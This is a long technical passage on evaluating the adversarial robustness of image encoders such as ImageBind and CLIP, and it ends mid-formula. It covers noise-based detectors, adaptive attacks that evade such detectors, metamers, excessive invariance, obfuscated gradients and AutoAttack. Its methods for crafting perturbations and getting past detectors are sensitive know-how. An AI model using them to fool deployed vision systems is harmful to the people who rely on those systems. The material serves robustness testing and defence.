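The factor of 100 applies to the movement of the whole embedding, so it can differ from the factor of 388 in the flat-boundary account, which applies to a single margin. A random change moves the embedding in many directions at once, and most of them hardly affect the lead of one name over another. Noise with σ = 0.3 moves an image by about 116. If the encoder stayed linear over that distance, the noise would move the embedding about as far as a change of 1.2 found by the search, but the movement would be scattered instead of all being directed towards one class.

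### Noisy copies of ordinary photographs

Salman and colleagues tested ImageBind's response to noise on one photograph from each of the ten Imagenette classes. They added the same 100 noise patterns to every photograph, which gave 1,000 noisy images at each noise level. According to their text, the model labelled all of them correctly for standard deviations up to 0.3 and began to make errors with stronger noise.

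A figure in the same paper contradicts this. Its caption describes two noisy copies of one photograph at a standard deviation of 0.3. The model labelled one correctly and the other as "church". This example may come from a separate set of noisy images. If the true error rate were 1%, a set of 100 copies would contain no errors 37% of the time, so an error in another set would not be surprising.

Even if the model classifies all 100 noisy copies of a photograph correctly, this is weak evidence about how far away the nearest error is. With 95% confidence, it rules out only error rates above about 3% for that photograph. By the flat-boundary formula, an error rate below 3% at σ = 0.3 means the nearest error is at least 0.56 away. The typical altered image, at about 1.73, is three times as far. A model can therefore pass this noise test on every photograph and still have a robust accuracy of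 0% for changes that people hardly notice.

The errors at higher noise levels suggest that the nearest errors are closer to the original photographs than the altered images are. If a flat boundary were 1.73 away, noise with σ = 0.5 would cause an error in about 1 of 3,700 copies, but the model made several errors in only 1,000 noisy images. A photograph with one error in 100 copies would have a boundary about 1.16 away. This fits the earlier observation that fully matching an embedding moves the image further than is needed to change its label.

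All these comparisons assume pixel values from 0 to 1, but the paper does not state the scale of the noise. On a 0-to-1 scale, a standard deviation of 0.3 is 77 grey levels, or 67 times the root-mean-square change in a typical altered image. If the researchers added the noise after rescaling the colours for the model, 0.3 could mean a different amount of noise. The paper also does not say whether they clipped pixel values that the noise pushed out of range.

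Salman and colleagues conclude that ImageBind is not robust to Gaussian noise. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, that conclusion is harsh, because noise of 77 grey levels badly degrades a picture and the model still labelled nearly all the noisy copies correctly. The contrast between this tolerance for random noise and the 0% score when a search chose the changes is more informative.

### Noise on the altered images

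A mislabelled image could be an isolated point, with correctly labelled images all around it. To test this, Salman and colleagues added noise to images they had altered, such as parachutes matched to the tench. At a standard deviation of 0.02, all the noisy images kept the wrong label with high confidence, but at 0.03 most went back to the right label. The researchers report similar results for other images and classes.

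If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise of 0.02 is about 5 grey levels and moves the image a distance of 7.8, more than four times the length of a typical alteration. This does not undo the alteration, because most of the noise is in directions that hardly affect the embedding. The altered images are therefore not isolated points, and weak noise from a camera or a screen would probably leave many of them mislabelled.

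A flat boundary does not explain the return to the right label at 0.03. If an altered image lies on the wrong side of a flat boundary, every noise pattern that moves it back across has an equally likely opposite that moves it further onto the wrong side. At most half of the noisy images can then recover the right label, however strong the noise is. If most of them do, the boundary must curve around the altered image, or the encoder must respond to noise there in a way that favours the original class.

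Ordinary photographs also kept their labels at noise levels about ten times higher than altered images did. Salman and colleagues suggest that the change in the Jacobian's singular values during the search may play a part, but they leave the mechanism open. In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) had observed similar behaviour in other networks, where noise partly undid an alteration and moved the scores back towards the true class. They suggest that common search methods find changes that fit one exact image too closely and stop working when that image changes.

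### Flagging an image when its label changes

The difference in sensitivity leads to a simple detector:

1. The program labels the image it has received.
2. It adds Gaussian noise with a chosen standard deviation and labels the noisy copy.
3. It flags the image as altered if the two labels differ.

The detector needs neither gradients nor the original photograph, and it adds only one pass through the model. Salman and colleagues report its accuracy on Imagenette at seven noise levels, where accuracy is the share of all images, altered and ordinary, that the detector sorts correctly. If the test had equal numbers of both kinds, an accuracy of *A* means that the share of altered images flagged exceeds the share of ordinary images flagged by 2*A* − 1.

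| Standard deviation of the noise | In grey levels, on a scale from 0 to 1 | Accuracy | Altered images flagged minus ordinary images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 50% | 0 points |
| 0.03 | 8 | 64% | 28 points |
| 0.04 | 10 | 100% | 100 points |
| 0.15 | 38 | 100% | 100 points |
| 0.3 | 77 | 100% | 100 points |
| 0.7 | 179 | 81% | 62 points |
| 0.9 | 230 | 50% | 0 points |

The paper does not state how many images of each kind it used, but the 50% at both ends of the table suggests an even split. At 0.02 the noise is too weak to change any labels. At 0.9 it hides so much of the picture that both kinds of image change labels equally often.

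Two entries are hard to reconcile with the other experiments. Ordinary photographs keep their labels at a noise level of 0.03, so the accuracy of 64% implies that the detector caught only about 28% of the altered images. Yet the same paper states that most altered images return to the right label at that level, though this may describe a small set of examples. The 100% accuracy at 0.3 would require every ordinary photograph in the test to keep its label, but the figure shows one that did not.

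Salman and colleagues recommend any level from 0.04 to 0.3 for this dataset. The lower part of that range is better according to the flat-boundary formula, because strong noise easily changes the labels of photographs near a boundary. For an ambiguous photograph whose nearest error is 0.1 away, the probability of a false alarm is 0.6% at a noise level of 0.04, 25% at 0.15 and 37% at 0.3. The level should still be somewhat above 0.04, since detection was already poor at 0.03. Imagenette has few ambiguous photographs because its classes are easy to tell apart. A set of similar dog breeds would have many more, so a tester has to choose the noise level again for every list of class names.

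The detector also needs labels to compare. An image search that ranks pictures by their embeddings has no labels, although an altered image could mislead it too. A program could measure how far the noise moves the embedding, but that method would need separate testing.

### A test that measures the shift in scores

Roth and colleagues built a more sensitive detector on the same principle five years earlier. It does not wait for the label to change but measures how noise shifts the scores. Suppose the classifier gives an image the label *y*. For every other class *z*, the detector computes how much the noise η raises the score of *z* relative to that of *y*:

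$$
g_{y,z}(x,\eta)=\big[F_z(x+\eta)-F_y(x+\eta)\big]-\big[F_z(x)-F_y(x)\big]
$$

Here *F* is the score before softmax. Some classes are easier to confuse than others, so the detector subtracts the average shift that noise causes in ordinary images of class *y* and divides by the standard deviation of that shift. It averages the result over many noise patterns and flags the image if the average exceeds a threshold for any class *z*. An altered parachute labelled "tench" would stand out because noise raises the "parachute" score more than it does in real pictures of tench.

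The researchers set the thresholds from ordinary images, so they can choose the false-alarm rate in advance. On ImageNet, the detector caught 99% of the altered images at a false-alarm rate of 1%, when each pixel value could change by at most 2 grey levels. The class with the largest excess also serves as a guess at the true label. On CIFAR-10, this correction gave 92% accuracy on altered images and 96% on ordinary ones.

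These results come from conventional classifiers with fixed classes. A vision-language classifier also has a score for each class name, its scaled similarity, so the same calculation is possible. But the detector needs an average, a standard deviation and a threshold for every ordered pair of classes, or 90 pairs for ten names and 999,000 for a thousand. Users who type in new class names would have to recalibrate the detector, and they may have no labelled photographs for this.

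### False alarms when altered images are rare

In the Imagenette test, about half of the images were apparently altered. In most applications the share would be far smaller, and most alarms could then be false. If *q* is the share of altered images, *D* the share of them that the detector flags and *F* the false-alarm rate, the probability that a flagged image really is altered is

$$
P(\text{altered}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{qD}{qD+(1-q)F}
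$$

Suppose a service receives a million pictures, 100 of them altered, and its detector catches 99% of the altered ones. The table shows how the result depends on the false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | Altered images flagged | Ordinary images flagged | Share of flagged images that are altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9.0% |
| 0.022% | 99 | 220 | 31% |

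The first row uses the detection and false-alarm rates that Roth and colleagues report for ImageNet. The detector would be 99% accurate in a test with equal numbers of altered and ordinary images, but in this service 99 of every 100 flagged pictures would be ordinary.

A detector with 100% accuracy in a test may still raise false alarms, because the test may have been too small to reveal rare ones. If the detector of Salman and colleagues had passed all 13,394 Imagenette photographs without a false alarm, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.022%, the value in the last row. If the test had included only 100 ordinary photographs, the rate could be as high as 3%, or about 30,000 false alarms per million pictures. Retesting suspicious pictures with new noise helps only if the false alarms result from an unlucky noise pattern, because a picture close to a boundary would keep setting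 off the detector.

### Images made with the detector in mind

The altered images in the ImageBind test were found without taking the detector into account, so the reported accuracy does not measure how well the detector would work against someone who knows about it and tries to evade it.

Experience with the earlier detector suggests that this matters. Roth and colleagues had tested their detector against informed attackers and claimed that even these attackers could not evade it. A year later, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined this detector and twelve other published defences. They got past all thirteen, reducing accuracy to substantially below what the original papers had claimed. Nearly all of those papers had included some tests against attacks designed for their own defence, but the tests were too weak.

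*Beware the Black-Box* (2020) traces the failure of the noise test to a common misconception, that a test built for certain adversarial examples will work for all of them. The simpler detector for ImageBind relies on a similar regularity, that images from one kind of search lose their labels under weak noise. Tramèr and colleagues argue that claims about such defences need much stronger tests, not that the ideas behind the thirteen defences are worthless. The detector could still help find images altered by someone who did not know about it.

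Adding a detector also changes how a tester should score the classifier. A photograph should count as a failure if any version of it within the budget is mislabeled by the model and not flagged by the detector, so the search for such versions has to account for both the model and the detector. The tester should also report the share of ordinary photographs that the detector flags, because a detector that flagged every picture would leave no failures to count.

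## Searching for different images with the same embedding

Gradient descent can also find pairs of images that look unrelated to people but have nearly the same embedding, so the classifier gives both the same label. This is the opposite of the failure found by the searches described so far, which start from a photograph and find a version that looks the same to people but has a different embedding.

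### Changes that leave the embedding unchanged

With 1,024 rows and 150,528 columns, ImageBind's Jacobian must have at least 150,528 − 1,024 = 149,504 independent directions Δ for which *J*Δ = 0. These directions make up its null space, and a small step along any of them leaves the embedding where it is:

$$
f(x+\Delta)\approx f(x)+J\Delta=f(x)
$$

The equation holds only to first order, because it omits terms that grow with the square of the step size. A long step can therefore change the embedding, and the null space differs from one image to the next.

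A program can turn any change into a null-space change by removing its components along the Jacobian's 1,024 sensitive pixel patterns *v*ₖ:

$$
\Delta_{\text{null}}=\Delta-\sum_{k=1}^{1024}(v_k\cdot\Delta)\,v_k
$$

This removes on average only 0.7% of a random change's squared length, but the embedding then moves about a hundredth as fast, according to measurements by Salman and colleagues.

Counting also shows that some images must have exactly the same embedding. With 8 bits per colour value there are 2^1,204,224 possible images, but an embedding made of 1,024 32-bit numbers can take at most 2^32,768 values, so at least 2^1,171,456 images must share a single embedding. Fewer than 2^760,000 images lie within 16 grey levels of any given picture, so the images that share this embedding can't all be near-copies of one another. But nearly all possible images look like noise, so the count does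 not prove that photographs of two different things ever share an embedding.

None of this is a fault in itself, since the same counts apply to a perfect encoder with 1,024 outputs. A classifier should give a parachute the same label under a blue or a grey sky. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call a change "nuisance" if people would keep the label and "semantic" if they would change it. In the three-pixel example, the third pixel never affects the embedding. This is harmless if that pixel shows the sky, but a fault if it is what distinguishes a parachute from a church. The Jacobian doesn't show which is the case, so a tester needs people to judge the images.

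### Unrelated photographs with one embedding

In a January 2024 paper, Salman and colleagues altered photographs of a church, golf carts, a flower pot, a cauliflower and a strawberry to match the embedding of a photograph of a boy with a tench. ImageBind then gave all five the same label as the photograph of the boy. The researchers also matched five other photographs, including ones of canoes and a ladybug, to a picture of sunglasses, and five more, including ones of umbrellas and a teddy bear, to a picture of a fountain. They matched a randomly generated image to a photograph's embedding as well.

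They got similar results with three CLIP encoders, whose embeddings have 512 or 768 numbers, and with five image-only transformers (BEiT, DeiT, Swin, ViTMAE and ViTMSN). For these models they give only examples, which show that such matches exist in many encoders but not how often a search would succeed.

Salman and colleagues conclude that the embeddings have limited meaning, because very different images can share them. This conclusion combines two separate failures. The church image that matches the tench contains a small hidden change. The unaltered photograph has a different embedding, and ImageBind's accuracy of 99.38% on Imagenette means that it nearly always tells churches from tench. The match is therefore the same failure as in the ImageBind test, described starting from the target image. A different failure would occur if someone replaced the fish in a photograph with something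 else, with no hidden change to compensate, and the embedding hardly moved.

Jacobsen and colleagues point out that, formally, one altered image can count as both failures. The altered church is almost identical to the original church, yet its embedding is far from the original's and matches that of the tench, a very different image.

Adding weak noise can help show whether a match depends on a hidden pattern or occurs because the encoder does not respond to the differences between the two images. Noise may break a match that depends on a hidden pattern, as it did for most of the altered images in the ImageBind test at a standard deviation of 0.03. If the encoder does not respond to the differences, the match should survive. The check is not conclusive, because some hidden patterns may also survive the noise.

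### Excessive invariance

Jacobsen and colleagues call a model excessively invariant if its output stays the same when its input changes in ways that should alter the label. To study this, they built a classifier that loses no information about the image, so that they could run it backwards. It outputs a score for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, along with many other numbers that don't affect the label. They combined the scores from one image with the other numbers from a second image, then ran the network backwards to get a new image.

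The new image looked like the second image, but the classifier gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first for all 1,000 classes. The classifier's error rate on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 29.5%, close to the 28.7% of VGG19, a standard network, so the result is not due to an unusually poor model. A gradient search on ResNet-152, a conventional network, produced the same kind of failure.

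These images are ambiguous in the same way as the church and the tench, since each is also a version of the second image that gets the wrong scores. A simpler experiment gives clearer evidence of excessive invariance. The researchers trained a classifier to tell apart points on two spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 10. It reached 100% accuracy, but in a plane they constructed with their method, they could move points from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the classifier's answer. A second classifier, trained on the numbers that the first one did not use, did not have this weakness in that plane, so the network had kept the relevant information but left it out of the scores.

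Jacobsen and colleagues blame cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. Minimizing it makes the scores predict the label, so once a few features do this well, training does little to include others. To fix this, they train a second classifier to read the label from the unused numbers, while training the main network to make this impossible. All the information about the class then has to go into the scores.

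CLIP's training loss may have a similar gap, because it only requires the right caption to score higher than the others in its batch. If no caption in the batch depends on a visible difference, such as which of two animals is larger, encoding that difference does little to reduce the loss. Jacobsen and colleagues did not test vision-language models, so extending their argument to CLIP needs separate evidence.

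### Metamers shown to people

*MAME*, a paper on finding metamers with human feedback, defines them as physically different inputs that a system processes as equivalent. The idea comes from research on colour vision, where two different mixtures of light can look identical. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same response in a model as a given photograph does.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested whether people recognise such images. They began with 400 ImageNet photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as dogs, boats and clocks. For each photograph and each chosen stage of a network, they started from grey noise and ran 24,000 steps of gradient descent to match the network's response to the photograph at that stage. They kept the resulting image, called a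 metamer, only if the network put it in the same category as the photograph and responded to the two more similarly than would be expected for random pairs of images.

Participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then chose one of the 16 categories. Random guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time. The 12 online image experiments included 270 participants in total, with about 20 in most experiments. In an earlier laboratory version of the task, people classified 88.8% of the natural photographs correctly, and the online participants did at least as well.

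| Networks tested | Participants | Recognition of metamers from the latest stages |
|---|---|---|
| Five standard networks trained on ImageNet | 22 | near chance |
| Five networks trained on larger datasets | 21 | near chance |
| Three self-supervised networks and a comparison network | 21 | approaching chance |

The networks still classified the metamers about as well as the original photographs. Metamers from early stages closely resembled the photographs and were easy to recognise. The second row apparently includes a CLIP image encoder, since Feather and colleagues cite the CLIP paper as a source for that group. This is the most direct evidence here that the problem extends to vision-language encoders, although the study did not test ImageBind.

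Starting from noise avoids one bias of the search by Salman and colleagues, which deliberately starts from a picture of something else. It does not fully remove the ambiguity, because a late-stage metamer that looks like noise could be noise with a small hidden pattern added. Such a metamer proves that an image can produce the response of a dog photograph without containing a recognisable dog, but not that the response would stay the same if someone removed the dog from a photograph.

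Other networks generally did not recognise late-stage metamers from a standard network either. Across 219 stages of the visual models, metamers that other networks recognised more often were also recognised more often by people. Feather and colleagues conclude that many of these invariances are peculiar to one network rather than required by the task. They suggest using other networks to screen for problems before running a much more expensive study with people.

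*Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026) generates images meant to be metamers for people rather than for a model. It compares CLIP with DINOv2, an image-only encoder, as the input to an image generator. DINOv2 gave consistently better image quality when the generator worked from the blurred view that represents peripheral vision. The paper argues that training CLIP to match whole images with captions limits how well it represents individual parts of a scene and their spatial relations. The comparison measures the quality of generated images, not whether people would recognise CLIP's own metamers.

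### Inverting CLIP embeddings

Inversion starts with an embedding and searches for an image that produces it. Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, started from random noise and searched for an image that matched a written prompt *t*. With *f* for the image encoder and *g* for the text encoder, they maximised

$$
\cos\big(f(A(x)),\,g(t)\big)-\alpha\,\text{TV}(x)-\beta\,\lVert x\rVert_1
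$$

*A* randomly rotates, shifts and rescales the image and changes its colour, sometimes also adding noise. The program chooses a new *A* at each step. TV, or total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, and the last term penalises large pixel values. The paper prints both penalties with a plus sign, which would reward noisy images unless the weights are negative. The search took 3,400 steps, starting at 64 by 64 pixels and increasing the resolution to 128 and then 224.

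Many of the results were recognisable, including a shiba inu in a beret and several well-known actors. The search used random transformations and penalties, which rule out many of the fine patterns that would otherwise match the target. Feather and colleagues, whose metamers were unrecognisable, left such aids out because they wanted to find any image that matched the target. When they added a smoothness penalty to a search on AlexNet, people recognised more of the metamers, but still far fewer than the natural photographs. A recognisable inversion therefore shows that some natural-looking image matches the target, but other matches may not look natural.

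In the CLIP study, the prompt "A big dog chasing a small kitten" produced an image of a big kitten chasing a small dog. CLIP's embeddings seem to represent which things and sizes are present better than which size belongs to which animal. Kazemi and colleagues connect this to earlier work in which shuffling the words of a caption had little effect on CLIP's scores. This kind of error hardly matters for telling a parachute from a church, but it would matter if the class names described relations between objects.

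Images generated by inversion from the prompt "A beautiful landscape" triggered a filter for sexual content in three separate runs. The words whose embeddings were closest to one of these images were mostly insults, while the words closest to the prompt all described scenery or pleasant things. A tester should therefore also compare an image with other texts, because a text with high similarity to the image may not be its best description. Kazemi and colleagues caution that behaviour found by generating images may not appear when people use CLIP normally.

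Embeddings also retain information that a classifier doesn't need. *Unlocking Visual Secrets* (2024) reconstructed 100 ImageNet photographs from the output of a CLIP image encoder, with help from an image-generating model. The mean PSNR was 13.2 dB, equivalent to an RMS difference of about 56 grey levels, and the SSIM was 0.50. The reconstructions were far from exact, but the paper found CLIP much easier to invert than a network trained only to classify images, and suggests that CLIP keeps more of the original image because it has to support many tasks.

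### The trade-off between the two failures

A model can become less sensitive to small changes by responding less to changes in general, including those that alter the class. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, explain why an ordinary robustness test can reward this. A simplified version of their example uses images that consist of only two numbers:

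- The first is −½ for a parachute and +½ for a church. People judge the class by whether this number is positive or negative.
- The second is −1 or +1. It has the same sign as the first in 99% of the collected photographs, but people take no notice of it.

Classifier A uses the first number and classifier B uses the second. With an L∞ budget of 0.99, the scores are as follows.

| Classifier | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy as usually measured | Agreement with people under every allowed change |
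|---|---|---|---|
| A, uses the first number | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| B, uses the second number | 99% | 99% | 0% |

The budget is large enough to change a parachute's first number from −½ to +0.49. People would then see a church. Classifier A also labels the image "church", which counts as an error because the test's label is still "parachute". Classifier B labels it "parachute" and passes. With a budget below ½, the test would correctly score A at 100%, since no allowed change could alter the class that people see.

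The same problem occurs in practice. Tramèr and colleagues altered handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset so that people would read them as different digits, changing each pixel by at most 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They asked 40 people to label 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. They counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% of the people who labelled the digit agreed on a new label. With a limit of 0.4, an automated method succeeded on 37% of its 100 images, and editing by hand succeeded on 88% of the images.

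One of the tested models came with a mathematical proof that it keeps the right label on at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automated examples, it gave the original label 96% of the time but the label people chose only 63% of the time. On the 50 examples edited by hand, it gave the label people chose 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the original label still applies after the change.

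Models built to resist small changes also did worse than an ordinary network when people had changed their label:

| Largest change per pixel | Ordinary network | Network trained on altered images (limit 0.3) | Binary-ABS, another robust model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 51% | 16% | 8% |

The percentages show how often each model agreed with people's new label. They appear to be based on only 21 images in the first row and 37 in the second, so the exact values are uncertain, but the direction is consistent. In a separate experiment, training with larger limits also led to less agreement with people. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) had already reported that robust classifiers were more vulnerable to such images than ordinary ones.

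These limits are much larger than those used for photographs. A change of 0.4 is 102 grey levels, about 25 times a budget of 4/255, at which people almost never see a different class. The trade-off is therefore unlikely to distort a test of ImageBind at 4/255, but it becomes more relevant at larger budgets. Tramèr and colleagues cite a change of 16 grey levels that made a cat look like a shower curtain print, which is also an ImageNet class. They also replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple at a Euclidean distance of 19, and showed that random noise of the same size was imperceptible. Under a budget that allows both changes, the model would have to keep the label "goldfinch" for the pineapple.

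No perfect measure of distance is available to solve this problem. Such a measure would always place images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one is as hard as perfect classification, because a program with such a measure could label any image correctly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

The metamer study found a seemingly opposite effect. For all five vision models that Feather and colleagues first tested, training on altered images made the metamers easier for people to recognise, although metamers from late stages were still harder to recognise than photographs. Tramèr and colleagues point out that their result concerns a model's final decisions within a limited distance and implies nothing about its internal layers. A model can therefore have more recognisable metamers and still keep an old label after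 an image has changed class.

Robustness to small changes also did not predict how recognisable the metamers were, so one test cannot replace the other. Among 25 visual models, all trained on altered images, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

### Running both searches

Testing for both failures takes three kinds of image, because metamers and visible edits answer different questions.

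| Search | Start | What the search or editor does | Evidence of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small change | A photograph | Changes the model's label within the budget | People still see the original class |
| Visible change | A photograph | Changes the class that people see | The model keeps the original label |
| Metamer | Noise | Matches a photograph's embedding | People can't recognise the photograph's class |

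The visible changes are the hardest to produce automatically. For images of digits, Tramèr and colleagues found the closest image of another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and changed the original to look more like it. They warn that this works only where comparing images pixel by pixel is meaningful, which it rarely is for photographs. A tester could instead replace the main object by hand, swapping a golf ball for a parachute, for example, and leave the background unchanged. As a control, the tester should also replace some golf balls with other golf balls, to check that the editing itself does not cause errors.

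The new class must be on the classifier's list of names. People should label the edited images without knowing what the editor intended, and only images they agree on should count. The tester can report the share of these images for which the model kept the original label, next to the robust accuracy. With 21 images and a share of one third, the 95% margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way, so comparing models usefully requires several hundred images.

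A tester searching for metamers also has to decide how closely the embeddings must match. CLIP's image embeddings occupy a narrow cone, so even unrelated photographs can have a fairly high cosine similarity. The threshold should therefore be well above the similarities between the same encoder's embeddings of random pairs of photographs. A metamer that people can't recognise is a reason to test the encoder further with visible edits, because it doesn't show on its own whether the encoder would miss a real change in a photograph.

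## Checking that the search is strong enough

A stronger search couldn't lower ImageBind's score of 0%, but it might lower a high score. If a search leaves 60% of the photographs with the right label, the tester has to show that the search would probably have found more errors if there were any.

### How a search misses errors

Projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual search inside a budget, can fail because of its settings alone. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) blame two common choices, a fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. With a fixed step size, the loss usually levels off after a few steps, so running many steps does not prove that a search is strong.

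Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the right name's probability. If *z* stands for the scores before softmax, *p* for the probabilities and *y* for the right name, its gradient is

$$
\nabla \text{CE}=-(1-p_y)\,\nabla z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla z_i
$$

When the model is nearly certain of the right name, every weight in this sum is close to zero. The computer may then round the gradient to zero, and the search stops moving. Croce and Hein show this on a model for small images, where the gradient was zero for almost every colour value. Dividing the scores by a constant, which cannot change any label, made the search effective.

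This matters for vision-language classifiers because they multiply the similarities by a factor of about 100. In the invented parachute example, the right name has a probability of 99.987%, so its weight in the gradient is 0.00013. Without the factor, the label is the same but the weight is 0.64. Numerical precision matters too. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, attacked chat models that use CLIP's image encoder and found the search stronger with 32-bit than with 16-bit numbers.

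### Defences that spoil the gradient

Some defences make the gradient useless without removing the errors. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways this happens and a remedy for each.

| Problem with the gradient | Typical cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| It is missing or wrong | A processing step with no useful slope, such as rounding | Keep the real step in the forward pass and use a smooth substitute in the backward pass |
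| It changes at random | Random changes to the image before labelling | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| It vanishes or explodes | A long optimisation loop that processes the image first | Search over a different set of variables, chosen so that the loop leaves the image unchanged |

If a program rounds every colour value to a multiple of 16 before passing the image to the encoder, a tiny change to a pixel almost never changes the rounded image, so the gradient is zero. The search can instead compute the encoder's gradient at the rounded image and use it to update the unrounded one. This gradient is only approximate, so the search may need more steps.

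Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted by a leading machine-learning conference in 2018. Seven relied on spoiled gradients. Adapted searches defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially, within the original papers' budgets. Adversarial training, one of the two remaining defences, kept 47% accuracy on the small CIFAR-10 images with a budget of about 8 grey levels.

### Five checks on a high score

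A photograph counts as resistant only if every search fails on it. The tester should therefore combine the results photograph by photograph, not average the accuracies from different searches. The following checks run roughly from the simplest to the most demanding:

1. More steps. The tester repeats the search with, for example, 10, 100 and 1,000 steps and smaller steps towards the end, until the accuracy stops falling. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make a chat model with the original CLIP encoder produce an exact sentence. With 10,000 steps and a budget of 2/255, all 150 attempts succeeded. With only 500 steps, the attack was much less successful.
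2. Random restarts. The search begins again from random points inside the budget. If one start has a 20% chance of finding an error near a photograph, ten independent starts have a chance of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.
3. Several losses. At least one should not depend on the size of the scores, so that a very confident model cannot bring the search to a halt.
4. A larger budget. Accuracy should fall as the budget grows, and eventually reach zero.
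5. A search adapted to the defence. It must include every step between the received image and the label, including any random noise, rounding or detector.

The fourth check works because a large enough budget makes errors unavoidable. With an L∞ budget of 128 grey levels, the search can turn every photograph into the same grey square. The classifier gives that square one label, so its robust accuracy on ten equally common classes is at most 10%. With a budget of 255 levels, the search can turn any photograph into any other, so robust accuracy is zero for every classifier except one that always gives the same answer. If the measured accuracy is above these limits, the search has missed errors that exist. The free search on ImageBind passed this check because it succeeded every time.

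The step size has to grow with the budget. Many studies of CLIP use 10 steps of 1/255, which is enough to reach the limit of a 4/255 budget. Starting from the original photograph, the same search can change a colour value by at most 10/255, so raising the budget from 10/255 to 16/255 would have no effect.

Athalye and colleagues list other signs that the gradients may be misleading: a single large step finds more errors than many small ones, a search without gradients does better than one that uses them, or random sampling within the budget finds errors that the gradient search misses.

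The absence of these signs does not prove that the gradients are sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, criticise researchers who treat the signs as a complete test, particularly for defences that add random noise inside the network. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the signs might not cover every case.

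### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to give testers fewer settings to get wrong. It runs four searches in a fixed configuration.

The first, APGD with cross-entropy, is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It takes 100 steps, starting with a step size of twice the budget. At checkpoints after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if neither the best loss nor the step size has changed since the last checkpoint. After halving, it returns to the best image found so far. Each step also keeps part of the previous step's direction.

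The second search uses the same method with another loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). If *z*₍₁₎ and *z*₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores, the basic form is

$$
\text{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}
$$

In the parachute example, the loss is −(31 − 22)/(31 − 18) = −0.69. Without the factor of 100, it is still −(0.31 − 0.22)/(0.31 − 0.18) = −0.69. The loss becomes positive when the classifier picks a wrong label. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets one wrong class at a time, and runs it for nine classes. This covers every wrong name when there are ten class names, but only nine of 999 with ImageNet's thousand. The variant also uses the fourth-highest score, so it needs at least four names.

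The third search, FAB, looks for the smallest change that produces an error instead of the highest loss inside the budget. It also targets nine wrong classes, with 100 steps for each. The fourth, Square Attack, changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help, for up to 5,000 attempts. It uses no gradients, so it is a useful check on defences that make the gradient unreliable.

Running all four searches on one photograph takes about 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 further forward passes. Once a search finds an error, the tester can skip the remaining searches for that photograph. For comparison, matching one Imagenette photograph to nine target embeddings takes about 27,000 gradient steps.

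Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported, and for 13 models it was more than 10% lower. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had already given guidelines, but Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow them could overestimate robustness.

In a separate comparison on 43 models, changing the loss from cross-entropy to DLR lowered average accuracy by four to five points, while adjusting the step size automatically, as APGD does, lowered it by one or two. With cross-entropy, average accuracy was 54.84% under the most effective version of ordinary PGD and 54.00% under APGD. With DLR, the figures were 50.47% and 48.53%.

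Croce and Hein stress that AutoAttack is a minimum test. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes the two scores that the public leaderboard RobustBench lists for each defence: the accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known estimate, which can be lower if someone has found a better attack. AutoAttack also cannot adapt to an unusual defence, so it does not replace the fifth check.

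### Fine-tuned versions of CLIP

With a small, fixed budget, the test separates models. The original CLIP fails almost completely, while versions with adversarial training keep part of their accuracy. The test would be of little use for comparing models if they all scored 0%.

The first method of this kind for CLIP was TeCoA, introduced in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (2022). For each training photograph, a short search finds a version within the budget that lowers the probability of the right class name. The program then adjusts the image encoder *f* so that this version gets the right name after all:

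$$
\min_f\ \sum_i\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ -\log p(t_{y_i}\mid x_i+\delta)
$$

TeCoA needs labelled photographs and a fixed list of class names, usually those of ImageNet. The encoder learns to tell these classes apart, but its results on other lists can get much worse.

Schlarmann and colleagues proposed FARE to avoid this. FARE uses no labels or class names. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, *f*₀, and trains the new encoder to give every altered version nearly the embedding that *f*₀ gives the unaltered photograph:

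$$
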